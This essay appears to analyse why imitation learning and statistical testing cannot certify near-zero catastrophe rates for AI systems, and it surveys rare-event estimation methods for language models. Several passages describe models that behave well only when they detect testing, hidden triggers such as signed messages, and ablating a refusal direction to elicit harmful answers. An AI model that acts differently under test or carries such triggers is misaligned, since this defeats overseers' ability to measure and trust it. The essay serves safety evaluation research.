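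The danger is greater in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator picks actions at random. If one action in ten is fatal and the missing mass is 0.37%, it has a 0.037% chance at each step of taking the fatal action.

No learner can avoid this problem in the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves this with an environment that has one common situation, many rare ones and a "bad" state with no way out. With N recordings, each rare situation comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) at every step. In each situation, the human always takes one action, chosen at random in advance, and the next situation is then drawn at random. Every other action leads to the bad state. The human never ends up there, so p = 0.

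In this environment, a learner can only guess in a state it has never seen. With S states and N recordings, any learner reaches an unseen state with an average probability of at least (S − 2)/(e(N + 1)) per step, where e is about 2.718. For 1,002 states and a million recordings, this is 0.037% per step, or 1.8% over 50 steps. With ten actions, nine guesses out of ten are wrong, so at least about 1.6% of runs end in the bad state.

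Consulting the human during training doesn't help, because a learner that leaves her path goes straight to the bad state and learns nothing more. A perfect simulator of the environment doesn't help either. In a second construction, each run stays in the situation where it began and only the human's action earns a reward, so a learner can predict exactly what every action does and still be unable to find out which one she would choose. The cautious imitator described earlier can escape this worst case because it can still ask the human for help after training.

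### Programs that match the human until something new happens

The worst case above assumes that the human's choices in different situations are unrelated. A learner that looks for general rules should do better, but it has to consider rules that fit all the recordings and then change.

The section on likelihood ratios described such rules in an idealised learner that weighs every possible program. Some programs match the human until an unprecedented event E and then switch to a different plan, and recordings can't reduce their share of the weight until E happens. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues work out how large that share is when the new plan is to maximise a given reward. A switching program needs extra code to describe E, the reward and how good the plan has to be, plus a fixed amount of code to find the plan.

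If the additions total Δ bits, the switching programs together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When E happens, the imitator assigns at least that much probability to carrying out the whole plan, even if no human would ever do so. Cohen and colleagues state this as Theorem 1, "Little constraint in novel situations". Their theorem is about how far a reward-maximising system can depart from the imitator, but the argument about weights applies to the imitator itself.

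The length of the plan makes no difference, because the imitator predicts from a history that includes its own actions. Suppose Δ is 20 bits, and the ordinary programs give each of the plan's actions a probability of 10%. If the imitator happens to take six in a row, the switching programs have nearly half the weight, and after eight they have 99%. From then on the imitator will almost certainly keep following the plan.

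Whether this matters for an imitator that only samples from its predictions depends on Δ. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But a program that does all this probably needs hundreds of bits, and 100 bits already gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Elaborate plans are therefore unlikely to appear by chance. But repeating the last action or not responding takes very little code and can be fatal in some situations, for example if a pilot keeps holding the nose down and flies into a hillside.

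### New events keep arriving

More data helps only by using up the simple unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by asking readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month of their life with the simplest one of their second month. This process is slow, because by their Proposition 2 the length of the shortest description of an unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even log log t (in base 2), which is only 8.4 when t is 10¹⁰⁰, eventually outgrows it.

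The proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of a trillion, so there is always a simple event of this kind ahead. But that step may be so far ahead that no imitator would ever reach it, so the proposition doesn't show that a simple new event will happen while the imitator is in use.

An unprecedented event will probably occur in practice. The first day after the last recording is unprecedented for every imitator, and specifying one day in a century takes only about 15 bits. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

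The recordings show people living through many unprecedented events without a change in character. In the idealised learner, each such event eliminates the programs that would have switched at that point, but programs that would switch at later events keep their weight. A different learner could count each of these events as a trial. After a thousand of them with no change, Laplace's rule would put the chance of a change at the next one at about 0.1%. Lowering that to 10⁻⁹ would take recordings of a billion such events.

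Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system weighs every possible program. But they describe their learner as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its problems are a warning about systems that come closer to that ideal.

Their experiment with the silent teacher, described earlier, is evidence that an ordinary neural network shares part of the problem. The trained teacher used most of its KL limit on its first few silences. The underlying language model then predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit, silent replies remained about as common under the 10-nat limit and became more common under the 20-nat limit.

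The experiment tested only part of the argument. The theorem relies on behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also note that an imitator acting on its own is fairly unlikely to produce such behaviours, and the teacher found silence because its training rewarded it for looking for them.

### Learning from structure

Counting is a crude model of learning because it ignores generalisation. A driving system that has learned from people who avoid walls, trees and pedestrians will probably also avoid a fallen tree across the road, even if it has never seen one. Fatal actions share features, and a learner that recognises these features can apply what it learned about one action to another.

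Sharing evidence in this way helps, but it only lowers the total probability of a fatal action to about 1/n after n clean recordings. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of fatal action and 10,000 clean recordings. If the learner applies Laplace's rule to each kind separately, their probabilities add up to about 10%. If it treats them all as "causing a crash" and applies the rule once, the total is about 0.01%.

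To estimate a probability below 1/n, the learner needs a rule that connects the rare event to common ones. In the earlier driver example, the rule is that steering corrections follow a normal distribution. A thousand recordings are enough to estimate the spread, and the learner can then calculate the 10⁻⁹ probability of a fatal swerve, although nobody has ever recorded one.

The calculation assumes that the normal distribution holds six standard deviations out. Suppose that the driver is distracted 0.1% of the time, and that the standard deviation of her corrections triples when she is. The probability of the fatal swerve rises to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 23,000 times higher. A thousand recordings would contain one distracted moment on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The learner has the same difficulty as with Ana and Ben, and can resolve it only by making an assumption about drivers.

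The assumption is reasonable for accidents that are extreme versions of everyday errors. It is much less reasonable for deliberate crashes, because nothing about how pilots normally fly is known to predict how many would crash on purpose.

Language models can also learn about rare events by reading about them. A model trained on text that gives the airline figure of 7 per billion could repeat that number correctly. But log loss trains the model to write about crashes as often as people do, which is far more often than pilots cause them. For this knowledge to make the model a safe pilot, the model would have to crash at the rate the text reports rather than the rate at which the text mentions crashes.

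### Caution as evidence of danger

People also behave differently when something terrible could happen, and that behaviour is common enough to learn from. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) builds on this idea, pointing out that a young animal can learn to fear a predator by watching its parent's reaction, without ever seeing an attack.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what a person wants from what she does. It normally can't distinguish a catastrophe from something merely unpleasant, because people avoid both. If a walker keeps one row away from a cliff, her path shows that falling is bad enough to justify the detour, but not how bad it is.

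Their test environment is a grid of four by six squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of it. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, and the player can reduce this risk by choosing a higher level of care. At level c, the intended move succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each additional level costs the same amount. A player's choice of level then reveals how bad she thinks the fall would be. Let a be the cost of one more level, s the chance that a failed move goes over the edge, and L the loss from falling. Moving up from level c − 1 to level c reduces the expected loss by 2^(−c) × sL. Ignoring the other effects of a failed move, a rational player stops at the level c for which

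2^c ≤ sL/a < 2^(c + 1)

With a = 1 and s = ¼, a player who stops at level 10 must believe that the loss is between 4,096 and 8,192. The learner can therefore infer the size of the catastrophe to within a factor of two, even though the player never falls.

Hanslope and Aitchison ran an existing method on 10,000 simulated runs in a version of the task with no care levels or random moves. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, although it is guaranteed to find the right answer with unlimited data. With care levels, 100 runs by a simulated expert were enough to show how severe the penalty was. One of the researchers then played the game ten times. The rewards inferred from those runs varied considerably but still reflected how bad the fall was.

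The result doesn't conflict with the limit for Ana and Ben, because the method assumes much more about the demonstrator. She must know where the danger is and match her level of care to it. The learner must be able to see that level of care, which was easy in the game because players set it by holding down a key. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that a real robot could use the speed of a person's movements as a stand-in, but have not tested this. The learner also needs to know how actions affect the environment.

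A pure imitator could benefit from human caution without inferring any rewards. If pilots go through a checklist before every landing, thousands of recordings show it, and an imitator can learn it like any other common action. By copying these checks, it also avoids many of the accidents they prevent. But a pilot who intends to crash is not trying to be careful, so the caution of other pilots gives the learner little information about how rare such pilots are.

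People are also careful only about dangers they recognise. An imitator running as a million copies can create dangers that no demonstrator has had to consider, such as a market crash caused by thousands of copies selling at once.

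## Measuring and certifying a near-zero catastrophe rate

A developer who can't learn a near-zero disaster rate from demonstrations can still try to measure it by running the trained imitator many times and counting the disasters. This doesn't require a theorem about the imitator's distance from a human or any assumption about how it learned. Running a program is also much cheaper than recording a person.

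### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs the imitator n times and finds no disaster. If the runs are independent and each ends in disaster with probability q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record of 300 tests gives an upper limit of 1%, three million tests give 10⁻⁶, and three billion give 10⁻⁹. The 95% means that an imitator with a catastrophe rate above the limit would produce a clean record at most one time in twenty. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

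When the acceptable risk is 1%, testing compares well with the theorems. In the earlier example, the theorem needed about 3,700 recordings of a human to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the imitator's disaster rate was at most about 1% if the human's was close to zero. About 460 clean tests give the same limit with the same confidence. But the theorem limits the probability of every event at once, while the tests cover only the disasters that the tester checked for. The tests also have to come from the same distribution as real use, and the tester has to recognise disasters. If she notices only half of them, the 95% limit after n clean tests doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

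The rule often rejects imitators that are safe enough. One whose catastrophe rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ has only a 5% chance of completing three billion tests without a catastrophe. The tester can allow a few failures, but then needs more tests to establish the same limit. The table shows what happens to an imitator with q = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the allowed rate.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a limit of 10⁻⁹ | Chance that the imitator passes | Disasters expected during the tests |
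|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 billion | 22% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 billion | 31% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 57% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 17.0 billion | 77% | 8.5 |

Nobody could run these tests in the real world, because they would cause several of the disasters they are meant to rule out. In a simulator, 17 billion one-minute runs would take about 32,000 years of computing, or a little over three years on 10,000 machines. Retraining the imitator produces a different system, so strictly speaking the count of test runs starts again with every new version.

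### What a prior adds

A tester who already has reasons to trust the imitator can combine them with the test results using Bayes' rule. If she starts by treating every value of q as equally plausible, she gets almost the same answer as before, a 95% chance that q is below 3/n after n clean tests. A prior equivalent to m clean tests lowers the limit to 3/(n + m). With a million real clean tests, a limit of 10⁻⁹ needs a prior equivalent to another 2,999 million clean tests.

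A tester might instead start with a few specific possibilities. Suppose she is 99% sure that the imitator never causes disasters and gives the remaining 1% to the saboteur from earlier sections, who strikes in 1% of runs. A saboteur would pass 2,000 tests with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, so after 2,000 clean tests her estimate of the disaster rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is this low only because she ruled out every rate between 0 and 1%. If she had also given a 1% chance to an imitator that fails once in a million runs, 2,000 clean tests would be almost no evidence against it, and her estimate would be about 10⁻⁸.

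More generally, a possible rate r adds roughly its prior probability times r(1 − r)^n to the estimate after n clean tests. The factor r(1 − r)^n is largest, at about 0.37/n, when r is about 1/n. After a million clean tests, the estimate can therefore be below 10⁻⁹ only if the tester initially gave less than about a 0.3% chance that the rate was near one in a million. An imitator with that rate would pass all the tests 37% of the time, so the tests do little to justify that belief, and the justification has to come from an argument about how imitators go wrong.

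### Software and cars

Engineers have faced the same problem with airliner systems, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level.

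They argued that redundancy does not solve the problem, because showing that two programs fail independently is as hard as showing the low failure rate itself. Suppose engineers test two versions of a program for 100,000 hours each without a failure, which bounds each version's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions fail independently, both fail in the same hour with probability at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, so engineers would have to test the pair together for about three billion hours to show that it meets the target.

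Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, a program that has run for t hours without a failure will run for another s hours without one with probability

t/(t + s)

After a program runs for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failing is 50%. A program needs 990 failure-free hours to have a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight, and about ten billion to have a 99.9999999% chance.

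In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths.

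A rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile is ten times the base rate used in most of the examples here. Cars are also easier to test because they have many nonfatal crashes that engineers can learn from. There are few minor versions of a deliberate airliner crash to count.

### Making the disaster more common on purpose

Researchers can reach lower rates with fewer tests by looking where disasters are likely. In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from another distribution, R, which produces disasters much more often than the imitator does. She then corrects for the change by weighting each disaster by Q(τ)/R(τ), the ratio of its probabilities under the imitator and under R:

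q = average over runs from R of [Q(τ)/R(τ) if the run is a disaster, otherwise 0]

Suppose q = 10⁻⁶ and R produces the same disasters in 10% of runs, so that each disaster has a weight of 10⁻⁵. A thousand runs of R then contain about a hundred disasters, enough to estimate q with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary testing would need about a hundred million runs for the same precision.

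The estimate is correct on average, but it can still be far too low almost every time. Suppose the imitator causes disasters in a familiar way at a rate of 10⁻⁹ and in an unforeseen way at a rate of 10⁻⁶. R makes the familiar disasters common but leaves the rate of the unforeseen ones unchanged. With probability 99.9%, a thousand runs contain no unforeseen disasters, and the tester reports about 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low, with nothing in her data to make her suspect the error.

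*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this approach on three small models with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most likely token, so only the input was random. The input tokens were drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as random Spanish words. The "disaster" was the model outputting one particular token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens that were output with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

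One importance sampler raises the probability of each input token according to how strongly the token pushes the model towards the target output, and treats each position in the input separately. A second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The random walk can find tokens that raise the target's score only when they appear together, and it did better on the four-layer model.

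### Extrapolating from ordinary runs

Importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the output behaves like a random number. A hidden trigger in a model might be just as hard to find.

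They therefore tried activation extrapolation, a method that doesn't search. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The researchers recorded the model's final activations on about 65,000 random inputs and split each one into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and the other containing everything else. They then combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial activations. Their estimate is the share of these that would lead the model to output the target.

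Pairing the two parts assumes that they are independent, and it helps only if both contribute to the event. If the event occurs whenever one part is extreme, regardless of the other, the pairing adds no information beyond the original 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation. On the four-layer model, the better importance sampler had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about a factor of five, compared with nine for activation extrapolation and fourteen for always guessing the same number. These figures include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have. More runs improved activation extrapolation only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

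### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting turns a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If half of all runs reach some milestone, half of those reach a harder one, and so on, an event thirty steps away has probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. At each milestone, the tester discards the runs that fell short and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that reached it. With a thousand runs at each step, she needs about 30,000 altered runs instead of billions of ordinary ones.

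Parulekar and Liu applied this to Wu and Hilton's models, but to activations instead of text, because it is easier to make small changes to numbers than to sentences. Their milestones measure the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They keep the altered activations realistic by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to activations recorded from ordinary inputs. The method has the advantage of not needing to find an actual input, but an activation that produces the target might not correspond to any text.

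For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no trigger at all and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's accuracy measure becomes infinite in that case, which is partly why they needed the correction. Parulekar and Liu proposed a penalty that stays finite. For an estimate x when the true rate is q, it is

∫ from q to x of (t − q)(t + c)^(−α) dt

where c is a tiny positive constant. They then rescale the result so that rare and less rare events count about equally. The tester chooses α according to which mistakes she fears more. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low cost about the same. With α = 2, which is Wu and Hilton's measure apart from the constant, the low estimate costs about 6.7 and the high one about 1.4.

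The choice of α changed which method performed best. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, activation extrapolation, which tends to overestimate, beat splitting for that reason. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system would probably prefer an estimate that errs high, even if it is less accurate.

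The "true" rates in these comparisons are also uncertain. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs contain about four occurrences on average, so the standard error of the "true" rate is about 48% of the rate.

### Unlucky draws from the model

These experiments leave out the risk that an imitator draws a disastrous sequence of actions by chance, even on a familiar input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often random sampling produces harmful answers in five language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Of the 313 harmful requests tested, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

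Their method uses importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model as R. They find a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests and partly remove it, which makes harmful answers more common without retraining. To keep the unsafe version close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay manageable, they can mix in some of the original's probabilities at every step and switch to the original after the first few tokens.

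The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. For example, it could estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Because 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm rates much below 10⁻⁴, this comparison doesn't check the far lower estimates that were also reported, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4.

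Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked much lower rates, down to 10⁻⁹, on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They used GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They created R by adjusting the original model's weights until the event became common, and limited the adjustment whenever a few samples started to dominate the estimate. Training doesn't require examples of the event, only a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to it.

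For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, in which particular tokens had to appear in the output, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were off by no more than a factor of about 16 (1.2 powers of ten). Yang and colleagues report this percentile because the average error can look small when a test happens to miss the rare, huge mistakes.

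Yang and colleagues also compared their method with the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts sampling techniques from statistical physics. That method starts with a complete text and changes it piece by piece, favouring versions that score higher on the rare property. It never found events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its small local changes, which make it hard to get from an ordinary text to an isolated group of disastrous ones.

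### Keeping the original model

Importance weights become less reliable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, a weighted sample is worth about 37% as much as an ordinary one for estimating an average. After 1,000 tokens, it is worth 0.0045% as much, so a million weighted samples estimate the average about as precisely as 45 ordinary ones.

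*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by drawing every token from the original model. The method generates many texts in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy those that look likely to turn harmful and discard some of the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 half-finished texts look likely to turn harmful. The tester replaces them with 500 copies and cuts the other 990 down to 500. Each text starts with a weight of 0.001, so the 10 have a total weight of 0.01, which the 500 copies share at 0.00002 each. A copy that turns harmful therefore adds 0.00002 to the estimated rate instead of 0.001, so the tester can measure rates fifty times smaller.

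The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the texts, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. To group them well, she needs an early sign of trouble, which she looks for in the model's activations. If a saboteur's text and activations look normal until the last step, the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate differently. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a bad output, then predict w, the highest such probability among many more queries. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the highest flood in a century. It suggests that −ln w often shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

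Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If w is the worst query's chance, −ln w falls from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies −ln w by two thirds, the worst of 10,000 queries has a 4.6% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 13% chance. The researchers fit the trend to only the ten most dangerous queries in the test, because typical queries are little help in predicting the extremes.

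The tests compared forecasts with actual results on deployments of up to 90,000 queries, using sets of 100 to 1,000 test queries. The queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the wider set of tests, forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50.

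Underestimates are the dangerous errors. Of those forecasts, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The method behind the forecasts also worked for some multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, although a model's answers may not match what it would do.

The longest forecasts reached a little under three powers of ten beyond the test, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to larger deployments, but checking this would have taken too many queries. The ten worst queries in a small test may also differ in kind from the worst in a billion. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that always triggers the disaster, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the forecast will describe only the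 ordinary queries.

### An estimate is not a certificate

The rule of three gives a certificate, because its limit holds with the stated confidence for any imitator, however strange its failures, provided that the tests match real use and the tester recognises every disaster. The other methods give estimates, which can be far too low without any warning. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence for testers to combine with checks on real inputs, not as guarantees.

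Importance sampling could give a certificate if the tester knew a cap on the weights. Suppose that Q(τ) is at most W times R(τ) for every disaster run. Then q is at most W times the disaster rate under R, and n clean runs from R limit that rate to 3/n. This gives

q ≤ 3W/n

To reach 10⁻⁹ with a million clean runs, W has to be at most 1/3,000, so R must make every possible disaster at least 3,000 times as likely as it is under the imitator, including disasters that nobody has imagined. The tester can calculate the ratio for any run she looks at, because both distributions come from computer models, but she can't check every possible run. She can guarantee that W is at most 2 by taking half the runs from the imitator itself, but the limit is then 6/n, twice as high as with ordinary testing.

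The methods are more useful for proving danger than safety. If a search finds a single disastrous run in a simulator, the tester can calculate its exact probability under the imitator, and q is at least that large. A run with probability 10⁻⁷ is enough to show that an imitator fails a 10⁻⁹ standard, whereas ordinary testing would need about ten million runs to have a good chance of finding it. Failing to find a disastrous run proves little, because the search may have missed one.

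### Changed inputs and longer runs

These figures all depend on the inputs used in the test. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 19% under the worst rewording, a factor of about 200,000. The team could still use a sample of 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst rate among new ones fairly well, because the new ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query.

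If no situation is more than c times as common in real use as in the tests, the rule of three's bound becomes 3c/n. A c of 10 or 100 might cover a new market or a new season, but keeping the same bound would then take 10 or 100 times as many tests. No modest c covers an attacker, because an attacker who finds one harmful input can send it as often as he likes.

The experiments are also much simpler than the work an imitator would do. Wu and Hilton studied a single output token, as did Parulekar and Liu. Angell and colleagues studied single answers, and suggest that testers could extend their method to conversations by simulating the user. The estimate would then depend on how well the simulated user matches real ones, and the weights would become less stable with every exchange. To test a day of office work, testers would also have to simulate everything the imitator might affect, such as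 colleagues and other software, and make the responses realistic even for actions that no colleague has ever taken.

### Disasters nobody defined

A tester must define a disaster before she can measure how often it happens. This is easy if the disaster is a specific token or a crash, but to detect harm in a long text she needs a judge, usually another model. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 and the true disaster rate is 10⁻⁹, there are 100,000 false alarms for every real disaster, so the estimate mostly reflects the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable enough system could cause harm that the judge fails to detect.

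Saved runs help a little when the definition of catastrophe changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues point out that testers can rescore the same weighted texts under a new definition and still get an estimate that is correct on average, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may fail on the new one. But somebody has to think of the new definition first, because no sampling method can count a catastrophe that neither the tester nor the judge would recognise.

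### When the imitator can tell it is being tested

The rule of three fails if the imitator behaves differently in tests than in use. A system that often causes disasters in use but never in a simulator will pass any number of simulated tests. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is still in training. They suggest estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use.

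Suppose one input in a billion contains a convincing sign of real use and the model always misbehaves when it finds one. Its rate of misbehavior on the broad distribution is then 10⁻⁹, about the lowest rate that researchers have checked in small models. As Wu and Hilton note, the tester would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not trigger it by accident on the other 999,999,999 inputs. She would also need to be able to generate the sign. If the model waits for a message carrying a digital signature that only one person can produce, the probability of drawing such a message from the broad distribution may be closer to 10⁻⁷⁷ (one in 2²⁵⁶) than to 10⁻⁹.

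A pure imitator could act differently in tests without any plan to deceive. People are usually more careful when someone is watching, and recordings of them show this. So an imitator that copies them well would also be more careful in any situation that looks like a test.

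## Whether a small error could produce a coherent catastrophe

The bounds allow an imitator's whole error to consist of disasters, and nobody can run enough tests to rule that out at a rate like 10⁻⁹. The remaining reason for optimism is that an imperfect copy of a person might make typos, choose odd restaurants and oversteer a little, yet never do anything as organised as sabotage. Whether this helps depends partly on how many wrong actions a disaster requires.

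### One wrong action or many

Some disasters need only one wrong action, such as a pilot lowering a plane's nose at fifty metres or a clerk transferring a company's reserves to a fraudster. Others need many actions that fit together. To plant a fault in thousands of computer systems, somebody would have to get access to them, make changes that work and go unnoticed for months.

Whether errors are organised makes no difference to a disaster that takes only one step. If the imitator gives the fatal action a probability of 10⁻⁶ at each of 10,000 steps, it causes the disaster in about 1% of runs. The risk is lower than the overall error rate would suggest only because most wrong actions aren't fatal. For example, an imitator that makes a mistake at one step in 1,000, and picks evenly among 1,000 wrong actions of which one is fatal, would take the fatal action with probability 10⁻⁶ per step.

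Engineers can sometimes make a disaster require two steps instead of one, such as by making software ask for confirmation before it deletes a database. If the imitator made each mistake with probability 10⁻⁶ and the mistakes were independent, it would make both with probability 10⁻¹². But people who have just asked to delete a database usually confirm, so an imitator that has made the first mistake will probably also make the second.

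### Why long catastrophes look improbable

The case that long catastrophes are safe from small errors has three premises:

1. The catastrophe takes k particular actions, none of which a person would take at that point.
2. When the imitator departs from human behaviour, it does so at random, so it rarely hits on the action that the catastrophe needs next.
3. Taking one of these actions doesn't make the next one any more likely.

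If all three are true, the probabilities multiply. Take the imitator above, which gives any particular wrong action a probability of 10⁻⁶ per step. A run of 10,000 steps offers many chances to take each action, so the probability of completing the plan in the right order is about

(10,000 × 10⁻⁶)^k / k! = 0.01^k / k!

The second column of the table gives the results. A plan with four steps already has a probability below 10⁻⁹.

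| Actions the plan needs | Independent errors | After the first action, each later one has probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10⁻³⁵⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

This clumsy imitator makes about ten mistakes per run. If a person would never make any of them, almost every run differs from a human run, so the total variation distance is close to 1. No imitation guarantee would cover this imitator, yet it is very unlikely to carry out a long plan.

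### When one departure leads to the next

Premise 3 is the weak one. The probability of a plan is always a product, but the factors are conditional:

P(plan) = P(first action) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

An imitator predicts each action from the whole history, including its own earlier actions, so taking the first action of a plan can make the rest likely. The argument for safety instead assumes that every action is as unlikely as the first. In the last column of the table, the imitator copies the human perfectly until it takes the first action of the plan, which it does with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step. It then takes each remaining action with probability 90%. Its runs differ from the human's at most 1% of the time, so it is a far better copy than the clumsy imitator, yet it is far more likely to complete a plan of two or more actions.

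The usual guarantees don't exclude it, because they average over the human's histories, and the human never takes the first action.

Accurate prediction can produce this pattern without any hidden plan. Suppose one office worker in 100,000 is an embezzler, and embezzlers always start by switching off an audit log. Honest workers switch it off once in ten million runs, so someone who has switched it off is an embezzler with probability 99%. Now suppose the imitator is perfect except that it switches off the log by mistake in one run in 1,000. It then correctly predicts what people with that history do next, and embezzles. It embezzles in about 0.1% of runs, a hundred times the human rate, although each of those runs contains only one mistake.

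The same mechanism can also make an imitator recover from a mistake. Suppose honest workers accidentally switch off the log once in 10,000 runs and then switch it back on, so that the worker is an embezzler in only 9% of the runs where the log is switched off. The imitator would then usually repair its mistake, and its embezzlement rate would be about nine times the human's. A mistake that innocent people also make is safer than one that only criminals make, because the recordings then include people recovering from it.

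The bottom row of the table somewhat supports the case for safety. Even with a 90% chance of success at each step, a hundred-step plan succeeds only three times in ten million runs. With 99.9% at each step, the figure would be 0.9%. For a catastrophe that takes many steps, the imitator must therefore start down the wrong path and then be very reliable in situations that nobody recorded.

### Cohen and Hutter's case

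Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that took control of humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, but they don't calculate any probabilities for sequences of errors. They consider being indistinguishable from humans a fundamentally safe target, and training pushes a capable learner towards it. They therefore think anyone who expects a catastrophe should show carefully, step by step, how training would miss that target.

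That demand is reasonable for a system that would seize control in most runs, but less reasonable for rare failures, because log loss hardly penalises them.

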